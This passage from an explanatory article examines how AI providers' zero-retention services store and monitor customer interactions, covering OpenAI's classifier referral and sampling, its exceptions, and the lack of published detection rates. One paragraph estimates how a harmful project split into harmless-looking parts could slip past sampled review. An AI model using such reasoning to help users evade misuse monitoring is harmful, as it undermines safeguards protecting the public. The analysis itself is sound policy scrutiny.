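The two systems may also differ in how much they store. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consultancy's reading of OpenAI's technical guide, says that the system stores an interaction for 30 days if a classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. The system might therefore store little of a harmful project split into harmless-looking parts, which a classifier might not refer. If the policy stored a random 10% of the requests that classifiers did not refer, the chance of storing at least two parts of a five-part project would be about 8%, and the chance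 of storing all five would be 1 in 100,000. Referring even slightly suspicious requests would raise both chances.

OpenAI also makes some exceptions to zero retention. It stores images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that people can review them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for certain models if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep flagged content and have people read it. OpenAI must give the customer written notice before withdrawing zero retention, which protects honest customers but also warns dishonest ones.

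### What outsiders cannot check

Gogia considers OpenAI's design technically feasible and sees verification as the harder problem. The provider's software has to read the text to look for misuse, even if the text is encrypted with the customer's keys. The privacy promise therefore depends on keeping employees from reading the text and limiting what the software sends back. A customer's access log can show that the software opened a record, but not what it did with the contents.

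Outsiders know even less about how well the detection works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and that evidence of effectiveness in real use is limited. Neither Anthropic's September announcement nor OpenAI's August preview gives a catch rate, a false-positive rate or the number of alerts a typical customer receives. Without these figures, a bank can't estimate from either document how many reviewers it would need or how much misuse those reviewers would find.
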